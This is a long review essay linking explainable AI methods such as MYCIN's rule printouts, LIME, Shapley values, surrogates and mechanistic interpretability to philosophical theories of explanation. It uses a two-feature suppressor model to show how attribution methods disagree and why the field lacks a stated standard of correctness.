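# Explainable AI and the philosophy of scientific explanation: the missing foundations and the attempts to supply them

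## What explainable AI methods produce, and what a theory of explanation adds

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods meant to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. Most of these models come from machine learning, in which developers let an algorithm adjust a mathematical function until its outputs match a large set of examples, rather than writing the rules by hand. A hospital might use such a model to predict which patients in critical care will die, and a bank to predict who will repay a loan. Doctors, loan applicants and regulators want to know why the model gave a particular output. XAI methods produce heatmaps, lists of scores, simplified models or diagrams of a network's internal workings, and the field calls all of these explanations.

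Philosophers of science have long debated what an explanation is, and the debate took its modern form in 1948. In *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024) remark that researchers have rarely connected this debate with the discussion of explanation in explainable AI.

### Programs that printed their rules

People wanted explanations of AI programs before today's neural networks existed. In the early 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists). MYCIN identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. One of its rules was, roughly, that if an organism is gram-negative and its shape is coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that it is Neisseria. These rules gave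 MYCIN's makers an obvious way to explain its reasoning. Scott, Clancey and colleagues held in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that if the rules adequately show why the program acted, printing them in English can serve as an explanation.

A doctor could type WHY whenever the program requested information. One question in a sample consultation was whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Typing WHY displayed the current goal (finding the organism's category), three facts already established about the organism, and the rule that would apply if the answer was no. A second WHY moved one goal higher, to the organism's identity. HOW worked in the other direction, listing the rules behind an established fact or showing that the fact came from an earlier answer by the doctor.

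Unlike many newer methods, these printouts reproduced the rules that the program actually used, but they still left a good deal unexplained. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes trying to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids tetracycline for patients under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but MYCIN didn't contain that reason, so it could only print the rule. Sometimes there was no medical reason. The program often tried one hypothesis before another only because someone had entered the rules in that order.

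*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the explainable AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, divides the history of explainable AI into three generations. First-generation systems, such as MYCIN, gave explanations by paraphrasing their rules. In the mid-1980s, a second generation began to fit explanations to the user's knowledge and goals, and to include the reasons for preferring one option to another. Expert systems then fell out of favour, and the review calls the roughly two decades that followed the "Explainability Winter". Interest returned in the mid-2010s with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Researchers in this third generation are again trying to reveal the inner workings of systems, and Mueller and colleagues expect that they may struggle to produce even the kind of explanation that their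 predecessors had judged inadequate by the early 1980s.

### Why a network is opaque although anyone can read its weights

A neural network has no rules like MYCIN's to print. It is a long chain of arithmetic in which each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights, of which there may be billions, to reduce the error on the examples. Anyone who has the file can read every weight and recompute every output, so *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) grants that networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense. But people lack an interpretation of the arithmetic in terms of the things the network is about. A single weight deep inside a network usually can't be read the way a coefficient can in a small linear regression that predicts blood pressure from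 age and body weight, where each coefficient belongs to a named variable and a reader can see straight away how the variables combine.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of opacity, originally for computer simulations, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies it to AI. A system is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for knowing what the system does and whether to rely on it. The same network can therefore be more opaque to a patient than to the engineer who trained it. Humphreys calls the opacity essential if it is impossible for the agent to know all of those elements.

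Access to the weights is not enough to understand a network because the weights are only some of the relevant elements. Kathleen Creel, whose analysis Duede follows, adds the high-level algorithm that turns inputs into outputs and how the weights implement it. No programmer wrote this algorithm; it arose in training. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that designers may not understand how the network learns even though they have full access to the learning process.

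An opaque model is popularly called a "black box" because people can see its inputs and outputs but not why one leads to the other. Opacity is not always a problem. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that scientists sometimes treat a model as a black box on purpose, to ignore details that do not matter for their task. Duede argues that opacity is a problem mainly when people treat an output as a finding that needs justification. A mathematician who takes a network's output as a hint and then proves the theorem by ordinary means does not need to know how the network produced it.

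### What goes in and what comes out

Most XAI methods are post-hoc, meaning researchers apply them to a trained model instead of building a model that is simple by design. Local methods explain a single output, such as one patient's risk score, while global methods describe the model as a whole.

Feature attribution is the dominant family of explainable AI methods. A feature attribution method takes a trained model and gives each input feature (a variable the model receives, such as a patient's age or the brightness of a pixel) a score that is supposed to measure its importance. A local method also takes one particular input and scores the features for that input. In the model of critical care patients that *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses as an example, a global method gives age a single score, while a local method gives it a new score for every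 patient. With images, researchers usually colour each pixel by its score to produce a heatmap.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. LIME generates variations on the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to these results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. If the original model outputs "flu", LIME might score sneezing and headache as counting towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

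Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. In XAI the features are the players and the model's output is the payout. To compute a feature's score, its Shapley value, one adds the features one at a time in some order, notes how much the output changes when that feature joins, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the changes. A model normally needs all its inputs, so somebody must decide what counts as its output when some are missing. Different decisions can produce different scores for the same model and the same case. SHAP is a widely used set of methods for approximating Shapley values.

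A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, that researchers fit to imitate a complex one. They train it to match the complex model's outputs on a collection of inputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. A surrogate can imitate the whole model or only its behaviour near one case. LIME fits a local surrogate whose coefficients also serve as attributions. Mattioli and colleagues ask what justifies treating facts about the surrogate as an explanation of the original model, and observe that most surrogates in use come without rigorous guarantees.

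A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a model's input that would have produced an output somebody would have preferred. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the model would have approved the application if their salary had been somewhat higher. These explanations are local and require no access to the model's internals.

Mechanistic interpretability requires access to a network's weights and its internal activity on chosen inputs. Researchers use these to try to identify the parts and computations that produce some behaviour. They look for learned features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for some property of the input, and for circuits, which are connected subsets of components that carry out an identifiable computation. The result is typically a diagram with a claim about what each part does. These explanations often cover one kind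 of behaviour over a range of inputs, so the labels "local" and "global" fit them poorly.

### What a theory of explanation is for

Philosophers call what needs explaining the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* mentions a police report that explains a traffic accident (the explanandum) by the driver's speeding and the ice on the road (the explanans). In XAI, it helps to specify the explanandum precisely, because an explanans that works for one explanandum may be useless for another. Someone who looks at LIME's scores for the flu patient may want to know why the model output "flu", how the model treats patients in general, or why this patient is ill.

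A description can be accurate without explaining anything. The encyclopedia's example is a bird guidebook, which correctly describes what a species looks like but doesn't explain why it looks that way. Nearly every theory of explanation accepts that description and explanation differ, but the theories disagree about what the difference is.

Most accounts still require an explanation to be true. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whose 1948 paper opened the modern debate, required every sentence in the explanans to be true, a requirement now known as factivity. Hempel regarded an account that meets all the other conditions but fails this one as only a potential explanation. Suppose a surrogate indicates that a loan model does not use the applicant's postcode when the model in fact relies on it. The surrogate may be clear, plausible and welcome to the bank, but it is at best a potential explanation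 of the model.

A valid argument with true premises can still fail to explain its conclusion. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (Valentino and Freitas, 2022) gives an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. John Jones is a man who regularly takes birth control pills, and no man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so John Jones does not become pregnant. The pills have nothing to do with the outcome. This is obvious, but it is much harder to state a general condition that Jones's sex meets and his pills do not. A theory of explanation has to supply such a condition.

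The same task arises for neural networks, where intuition helps far less. A complete printout of a network's weights is true and, together with the input, is enough to derive the output, but few people would accept it as an explanation. A theory of explanation has to either specify what the printout lacks or justify the surprising view that it lacks nothing.

People mostly want explanations because they want to understand, and philosophers disagree about how explanation provides understanding. Hempel was wary of the word "understanding" and kept it out of the logic of explanation, but he allowed that an explanation lets us understand an event in one sense, by showing that it was to be expected. Michael Friedman held that science improves understanding when it reduces the number of phenomena we must accept as independent of each other. Salmon held that understanding comes from seeing how an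 event fits into a network of causes. None of them would have accepted a feeling of familiarity as understanding, since a wrong explanation can produce that feeling as easily as a right one. This matters for XAI because people can easily believe a heatmap that highlights the part of an image they expected.

Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive-nomological account treats an explanation as a deduction of the explanandum, the thing to be explained, from particular conditions and at least one law of nature. On interventionist accounts, an explanation identifies variables whose change would change the explanandum. A mechanistic explanation describes parts and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon. Other philosophers explain some behaviour by a system's network structure, the pattern of connections among its parts. Unificationists such as Friedman and Philip Kitcher hold that explaining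 something means bringing it under a pattern of argument that also covers many other phenomena. On Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic account, an explanation answers a why-question, and the context determines both the alternatives being considered and what counts as relevant. Defenders of idealization relax factivity, the requirement that an explanation be true, and accept deliberate falsehoods where these help understanding.

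### A model with two features

A very small model is enough to compare these accounts on. It adapts an example from Haufe and colleagues, with numbers chosen for illustration.

The target Y, which the model has to predict, is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The feature X2 is a whole number from −3 to 3, with all seven values equally likely, and it is independent of Y. The other feature is X1 = Y − X2. The model receives x1 and x2, without Y, and computes

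f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2.

Since X1 + X2 = (Y − X2) + X2 = Y, the model is always right. Only fourteen cases can occur, each with probability 1/14, and the table gives X1 for all of them.

| | X2 = −3 | X2 = −2 | X2 = −1 | X2 = 0 | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = +1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Y = −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |

X2 alone does not help predict Y, because each of its values occurs equally often with Y = +1 and Y = −1. The model uses X2 to cancel the disturbance that X2 causes in X1. X2 is what statisticians call a suppressor, a variable that is unrelated to the target but improves prediction by removing noise from another input. Popular attribution methods still give suppressors a non-zero score. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes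 with age, so a good model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual.

The case to explain is the last one in the table's upper row, where x1 = −2, x2 = 3 and the model outputs 1.

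## How the field built methods before defining explanation

Critics of XAI complain that its researchers produced many methods without first deciding what an explanation is. Mattioli and colleagues report a widespread belief that the field lacks a convincing unifying foundation, and cite machine learning researchers and philosophers who have called for clearer concepts. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent version of this criticism in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that the field reversed the natural order of research by developing methods before settling what the methods should achieve and how to tell whether they had achieved it.

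Moshkovitz and colleagues find definitions missing at several levels. Researchers don't agree on what counts as an explanation, or even on what a feature attribution is, and those who explain models in terms of "concepts" rarely define the term. Many methods have settings whose meaning nobody has specified. For example, a user of LIME must decide how far variations of an input may stray from the original, but it's unclear what this choice is supposed to control in the explanation. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, has several tests that measure different things, so one method can pass some and fail others. Authors often don't say who should use an explanation or for what purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that promise to help users, and they largely exempt research on a network's internals whose goal is scientific understanding.

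### Early critics, 2016 to 2020

Most of these complaints are about ten years old. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) noted that researchers kept calling models "interpretable" without defining the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition or the term was ill-defined, and after reading the literature he concluded that it was ill-defined.

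Lipton found that people wanted interpretability for different reasons: to trust a model, learn about causes, know whether the model would keep working in new conditions, get useful information for a decision, or check that decisions were fair. An explanation can serve one of these aims and fail another. He cites a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This matched the data because those patients had received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment would have endangered them. An accurate explanation of how the model used asthma would help someone checking the model, but it would mislead someone who took it to mean that asthma lowers the risk of death.

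The meaning of "transparent model" varied just as much. It might mean that a person can step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that the training algorithm is well understood. Lipton used these meanings to question the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Mathematicians understand the training of linear models far better, but a linear model with a huge number of inputs may be harder to step through than a compact neural network. He concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should specify a definition, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc method should state its objective and show that the method achieves it.

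Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, counted more than 20,000 publications on the subject in five years. They wrote that researchers usually defended a claim of interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared that a class of models, such as linear models with few features, was interpretable and looked for the best model in that class. Both approaches, they wrote, rely on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They thought this was a reasonable start but didn't help with harder comparisons, such as whether a model with few features is more interpretable than one that compares each case with a few typical examples.

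Doshi-Velez and Kim adapted a dictionary definition of interpretability, the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, but admitted that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. They hoped to make progress by experiment instead, and described three kinds of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in their real work, and researchers measure whether, for example, doctors make better diagnoses. In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simpler task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation and an input. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, only a computed stand-in for quality, such as the number of features in the explanation. They considered these stand-ins most appropriate after experiments with people had validated them.

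*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) complains that most work in XAI uses only the researchers' own intuition of what makes a good explanation, although psychologists and philosophers have long studied how people explain things to each other. *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) warns that AI researchers are building explanatory agents for themselves rather than for the intended users. It draws on what it calls a light scan of the literature, but *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that fits the complaint well. The inventors of layer-wise relevance propagation, a popular way of making heatmaps, stipulated that an explanation divides the model's output into a sum of contributions from the inputs. Most of their experiments then aimed to demonstrate the visual quality of the heatmaps.

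The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). According to Andrea Pederferri's summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Krishnan doubts that the concept is clear enough to implement, and she points out that people mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness or privacy. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) quotes her objection that the field characterizes "one possible solution as the problem itself". A bank worried about discrimination, for example, could compare its approval rates across groups without explaining individual decisions. Gautam (2025), in *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP*, also credits her with separating causal explanations from justificatory ones; an explanation of what caused a loan refusal, for instance, may not justify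 it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim had already given a partial answer to Krishnan. They agreed that many systems need no explanation, including those that sort mail by postcode, but thought people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a model. The bank can test for the kinds of discrimination it has thought of, and an explanation might reveal one it hasn't. This is a good reason to want explanations, but only if they are correct.

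### A count of 617 papers

To see what researchers work on now, Moshkovitz and colleagues searched the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the 617 papers that were primarily about explainability and to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about the claims in each paper. They did not use it to judge whether the claims were right.

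| What the authors claimed | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new method as the main contribution | 77% |
| Experiments testing faithfulness | 56% |
| Mathematical theory as the main subject | 20% |
| A new metric for evaluating explanations | 17% |
| A formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| A user study | 11% |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that at least 45% of the papers contain tests of faithfulness but no formal definition of what the researchers are trying to achieve. The theoretical work doesn't fill this gap. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that it typically dealt with issues peripheral to explainability.

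The figures are less precise than they look. To check the language model, the team answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. Errors matter most for rare answers. If the model were wrong 12% of the time, whether the correct answer was yes or no, it would find formal definitions in about 12% of papers even if there were none. The 77% for new methods is much more reliable, but it would be more informative if compared with the share for machine learning papers in general, since these conferences publish new methods on every subject.

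The survey's count also has problems. The team gives the years as 2023 and 2024, but its results include ICLR 2025. About half of the papers concern models that their authors call interpretable by construction, and only a quarter are primarily about post-hoc explanation, the main target of the criticism. A formal definition is also more than Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves ask for. They say that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical as long as it specifies what is being explained and for whom. The survey doesn't show how many papers meet that standard.

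The team found the same pattern when it ran the same questions on papers from two 2025 conferences, CVPR for computer vision and ACL for language processing. The language model found formal definitions in none of the CVPR papers and under 4% of the ACL papers. About a fifth of the papers in each set included user studies.

### What 34 users reported

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explainability method. Forty-three people answered. The main results cover 34 of them, leaving out nine who had used only inherently interpretable models.

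Eighteen of the 34 people had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, sixteen because it was popular, and ten because of the rigorous research behind it. (They could give more than one reason.) Eight had not checked whether the explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. The most common check, used by fifteen people, was to compare the explanations with expert knowledge. This can lead experts to reject a correct explanation. In the two-feature model, an expert who knows that X2 is unrelated to the target might well reject an explanation that gives X2 any weight, even though the model always adds X2 to X1.

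Most people were nevertheless satisfied. Fifteen said the method had helped significantly, eleven moderately and five slightly, while one said it hadn't helped. But fifteen also said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, so it is hard to know whether their satisfaction reflects good explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues point to earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations that they misunderstood and misused. They also concede that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Twenty-four of the 34 worked in academia and only six in industry, so the sample is a poor guide to practice in banks and hospitals.

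### Why the methods came first

Post-hoc methods are relatively easy to produce. A researcher can apply a new one to a standard image classifier and publish the heatmaps. As Lipton noted, this doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy. Studies with people are slower and more expensive. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, on anecdotal evidence, that machine learning researchers avoid them for this reason. They also ask reviewers to treat a clear problem statement or a careful evaluation as a contribution in its own right, which reviewers presumably haven't been doing.

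Regulation created a demand for explanations before anyone had settled what would count as one. Many read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to apply from 2018, as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim cited it as a reason for urgency, and Mattioli and colleagues credit it with much of the field's later prominence. Lipton asked how anyone could prove such an explanation correct rather than "merely appeasing". The law probably did more to attract attention and funding than to shape everyday practice, since only three of the 34 people surveyed named regulatory compliance as a goal.

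Neither of these would have mattered so much if bad explanations had been easy to detect. When a classifier labels a cat as a dog, a researcher can check its answer against the correct label, but a heatmap has no correct label to check against. Even in the two-feature model, where everything is known, people can disagree about whether a non-zero score for X2 is a mistake. The score is correct if it means that the model uses X2, but wrong if it means that X2 is related to the target, which is the meaning assumed in the formal results of Haufe and colleagues. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that technical flaws eventually emerged in the methods it examines and that researchers repaired or replaced many of them. This happened one method at a time, after publication.

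### Does the field need a definition?

Deep learning is the obvious counterexample to the claim that a field needs foundations before it can progress. Its researchers found architectures and algorithms that worked long before anyone could explain why, and the theory is still incomplete. XAI might develop the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could measure progress by accuracy on shared tests, while XAI has no comparable measure. I think this reply succeeds, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that XAI needs a way to measure progress, which is less than a theory of explanation. Still, anyone who designs such a measure has to decide either what a correct explanation of a given model would be or what task an explanation should help with, and that decision already defines explanation for that purpose.

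*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) quotes the machine learning researcher Kevin Murphy as claiming that no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. Lipton's argument makes this plausible, since one formula is unlikely to cover such different aims. But Lipton concluded that each claim of interpretability needs its own definition. Counterfactual explanations show that this is feasible, because anyone can check whether a proposed change to the input alters the output.

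In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin urges people to avoid the problem by using interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, agree where this is feasible, but nobody knows how to build an interpretable large language model. Rudin's proposal also depends on knowing which models are interpretable, a question Lipton found nobody had answered.

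Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research is less worried, arguing that a model and its explanation can both be useful even when both are incorrect. He may be right, but people can't tell whether an incorrect explanation is useful without saying what it is for. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, instead rejects the diagnosis because he thinks a standard of correctness already exists. He argues that this standard is the causal model that governs the system, and that the difficulty is discovering it.

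### Interpretability as agreement with a user

Barbiero and colleagues offer a general definition despite Murphy's doubts. They complain that earlier definitions give no guidance to someone designing an interpretable model. In theirs, a model *m* is interpretable to a user if the user, given the same inputs in familiar terms, reaches the same results. Let *h* be the user's way of reasoning and *τ* a translation from the model's variables into the user's. Then *m* is interpretable to that user if

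τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

One can either run the model and translate its output (left), or translate the input and let the user work out the answer (right).

The two-feature model is fully interpretable in this sense to someone who knows that X2 disturbs X1 and that the model adds the two together. Another user might think that only X1 matters and go by its sign. She would agree with the model in eight of the fourteen cases, get four wrong (including x1 = −2, x2 = 3) and have no answer in the two where X1 is zero. Barbiero and colleagues would call the model partially interpretable to her. They accept that interpretability comes in degrees and depends on the user, and that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and user.

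Most real models have too many possible inputs to check the condition directly. Even a ten-by-ten image of black or white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30. To shorten the check, Barbiero and colleagues assume that a much smaller set of variables, C, keeps practically all the input's information about the output. Once C is known, each original input X_j must add no information about the output Y, which they write as I(Y; X_j | C) = 0. The translation must also be sound, meaning that the user's word applies to the same objects as the concept it translates. "Red" may become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one". They prove that one can verify interpretability in fewer steps than the full check exactly when such a set of variables and such a translation exist.

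These are large assumptions to make about a trained network. Much of interpretability research is an attempt to find out whether a small set of variables carries the relevant information and whether those variables match any human concepts.

The definition also compares only results. Someone who had memorised the model's output in all fourteen cases would satisfy it without knowing that the model uses X2 to cancel a disturbance in X1. Barbiero and colleagues define precisely when a user can predict a model, but a person can predict an output without being able to explain it.

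## What goes wrong when no standard of correctness is stated

The two-feature model is fully known. It adds x1 and x2, so for the inputs −2 and 3 it outputs 1. Yet three standard attribution methods used to explain this output give three different pairs of scores, even though the arithmetic is correct in each.

### Three sets of scores for one addition

Adding one unit to x1 or x2 adds one unit to the output, so the gradient gives the scores (1, 1) in every case.

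Shapley values need a value v for the output when only some of the features are known. With two features, X1 can join first or second, and its score is the average of what it adds each time:

score of X1 = ½[v(x1) − v(none)] + ½[v(x1, x2) − v(x2)].

The formula for X2 is the same with the features exchanged. With a marginal baseline, one replaces a missing feature by values from its whole distribution, whatever the other feature happens to be. Both features average zero, so v(none) = 0, v(x1) = −2, v(x2) = 3 and v(x1, x2) = 1. This gives

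X1: ½(−2 − 0) + ½(1 − 3) = −2

X2: ½(3 − 0) + ½(1 + 2) = 3.

Conditional expectations use only values of the missing feature that occur together with the known feature's value. The value x1 = −2 occurs in two of the fourteen cases, once with output 1 and once with output −1, so v(x1) = 0. The value x2 = 3 also occurs once with each output, so v(x2) = 0. Each feature therefore adds 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second, which gives scores of (0.5, 0.5).

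| Method | X1 | X2 | A question these scores could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | How fast does the output change if only this number changes? |
| Shapley, marginal | −2 | 3 | How far does this number push the output from its average, if the features vary independently? |
| Shapley, conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does learning this number change the output one should expect? |

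All three questions are sensible, but the scores that answer them are usually all labelled "importance" when users see them. The value x1 = −2 is not evidence for or against an output of 1, since it occurs equally often with both values of Y, but a doctor who saw the scores (−2, 3) might conclude that it was evidence against. The marginal method gives x1 a score of −2 partly because it uses combinations that never occur, such as x1 = −2 with x2 = −3, for which the model would output −5.

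X2 gets credit from all three methods, although on its own it carries no information about Y. (The conditional score for X2 does drop to zero in the four cases where X1 alone settles the answer, such as x1 = 4.)

Opacity can't be the cause of this confusion, because anyone can read the whole model. Someone who followed Rudin's advice to use interpretable models would have the same trouble. Haufe and colleagues point out that the weights of a simple model don't reveal what the model uses each feature for. Suppose x1 and x2 were two independent test results, each giving some evidence of a disease. A model that added them would have the same weights and gradient, but it would be combining two pieces of evidence instead of using one number to correct another. One has to know how the data arose to tell these two cases apart.

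### A minimum condition for importance

Haufe and colleagues, in the April 2026 revision of their paper, discuss a condition that they call the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if a non-zero score (or a statistically significant one, where chance affects the scores) always indicates that the feature is associated with the target:

X_j receives a non-zero score ⇒ X_j and Y are not independent.

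The condition restricts only nonzero scores. A method may give zero to a feature that is associated with the target, for instance because the model ignores it. A method that gave every feature zero would also satisfy the condition, so it cannot fully define a good explanation. Haufe and colleagues describe the condition as necessary but not sufficient.

All three methods in the table violate it. To show that this is not a quirk of one artificial model, Haufe and colleagues use a more general case, their Example A. The target Y is again +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the features are

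X1 = Y + H1 and X2 = H2,

where H1 and H2 are normally distributed noise with standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. X2 is pure noise, but if c is not zero it carries information about the noise in X1. The best guess of H1 from X2 is k·X2, where k = c·s1/s2, and the best classifier subtracts this guess from X1. After scaling so that the squared weights add up to one, its weights are

w1 = α and w2 = −αk, with α = 1/√(1 + k²).

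The weight on the suppressor can be arbitrarily large relative to the weight on X1. If the variances are 0.8 and 0.5, which Haufe and colleagues use in their illustration, and the correlation is 0.8, then k is about 1.01 and the suppressor has a slightly larger weight than X1. Keeping only the top-ranked features would therefore not remove it.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out what popular methods compute for this classifier.

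| Method | Score of the suppressor X2 |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −αk |
| Shapley values with a marginal baseline; partial dependence plots | −αk·x2 |
| Permutation importance (the extra error after shuffling a feature) | 2α²c²s1² |
| Pixel flipping (the extra error after removing a feature) | α²c²s1² |
| Pattern (the covariance of a feature with the model's output) | 0 |
| FIRM (how much the expected output varies with a feature) | 0 |

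The first four rows are zero for every input only when the noise is uncorrelated. LIME, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, counterfactual explanations and conditional Shapley values also give the suppressor a role. So does pixel flipping, which researchers use to test whether other methods are faithful. Removing the suppressor makes the model worse, so the test rewards methods that highlight it.

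All the methods that pass use the correlations in the data. In the two-feature model, the Pattern score of X2 is its covariance with the output. The output always equals Y, which is independent of X2, so X2 scores 0, while X1 scores 1.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, found the same division by experiment. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each eight pixels by eight. The class affected two patches on the left, and a distracting pattern covered the upper left and upper right corners, so nothing in the right half was related to the class. Linear classifiers reached nearly perfect accuracy on the clearest images. They then scored how well each explanation method separated class-related pixels from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at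 around 0.6, whereas Pattern and FIRM came close to 1. Some methods gave more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distraction, than to the lower left corner, which contained only the signal.

### What users would get wrong

Haufe and colleagues argue that people who use attributions to check models, make scientific discoveries or choose interventions assume that the attributions have the statistical association property.

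A radiologist checking a cancer model would probably trust it more if the heatmap highlighted tissue she also considered suspicious, and might reject it if the heatmap highlighted something known to be unrelated to cancer. If the highlighted feature were a suppressor, she would be rejecting a good model. Checks for discrimination can go wrong in the same way. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be treating sex as evidence about future performance, or it may be removing differences between the sexes from some other measurement. In the two-feature model, the weight on X2 is 1, yet the output is statistically independent of X2. If X2 were a protected attribute, every group would have the same rate of positive outputs, but a regulator who looked only at the scores could easily suspect that the rates differed.

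In scientific discovery, the danger is that an explanation gives researchers a false lead. When a model predicts a neurological disease and a method highlights a brain region, readers tend to take the region for a correlate of the disease, or even a cause. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one region and uses a second region to measure noise. Many methods would highlight both regions, even though the disease doesn't affect the second.

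Someone choosing an intervention might act on such a lead. In Example A, if the noise is correlated, the smallest change to the input that reverses the classifier's decision always includes a change to the suppressor, X2. But changing X2 in a real patient would not affect Y.

However, the property considers only one feature at a time. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and Y is +1 when they land the same way up and −1 otherwise. Each coin alone is independent of Y, although together they determine it. A method that satisfies the property could not identify either coin as important. Haufe and colleagues mention diseases that depend on a complex interaction of several genes as something XAI might help discover. In the purest interaction of this kind, no single gene would be associated with the disease, so a method wouldn't need to satisfy the property to serve that purpose.

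This is not easy to fix. If a feature counted as important whenever it helped to predict Y once the other features were known, the coins would count as important again, but so would X2, which is extremely helpful to anyone who knows X1. A coin differs from a suppressor in how the data were produced, since the coins determine Y while X2 disturbs a measurement of Y.

PatternLocal, the method Gjølbye and his co-authors propose, illustrates the difficulty. It fits a simple linear model around one case, as LIME does, but then scores each feature by how closely the feature varies with the linear model's output among similar training cases. They tested it on a problem with two interacting features and a suppressor. PatternLocal gave credit to both interacting features and, unlike LIME and gradients, gave the suppressor a score of almost zero. These scores seem right, but each interacting feature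 is independent of the target by itself, so PatternLocal violates the property here.

### Could the scores be right about the model?

One can object that Haufe and colleagues fault attribution methods for not doing something they were never meant to do. The model does add x2, and an attribution that describes what the model computes should show that. In their paper on the tiny images, Wilming and colleagues distinguish the set of features that influence the model from the set that are statistically related to the target. In the two-feature model, the first set contains X1 and X2 and the second contains only X1.

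The objection is right for some purposes. An engineer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know that the model relies on X2. If she took a zero from Pattern to mean that X2 could be removed, she would be left with X1, and the best possible model using X1 alone gets only nine of the fourteen cases right. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers may have this purpose and that different users need different kinds of explanation.

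But defending the scores as facts about the model works only for someone who has stated which question they answer and keeps to it. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, suggests that a doctor could look at the highlighted symptoms and decide whether to trust the diagnosis. She would be comparing the scores with what she knows about the disease, so they would have to give her information about the disease. Someone who defends the scores as facts about the model can't then recommend them for this use.

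"What the model computes" is also too vague to determine a single set of scores. The gradient and the marginal Shapley values describe the same addition but differ on whether X1 counts for or against the output. Neither shows that the model uses X2 to cancel a disturbance, which is probably what most people would want to know about the model.

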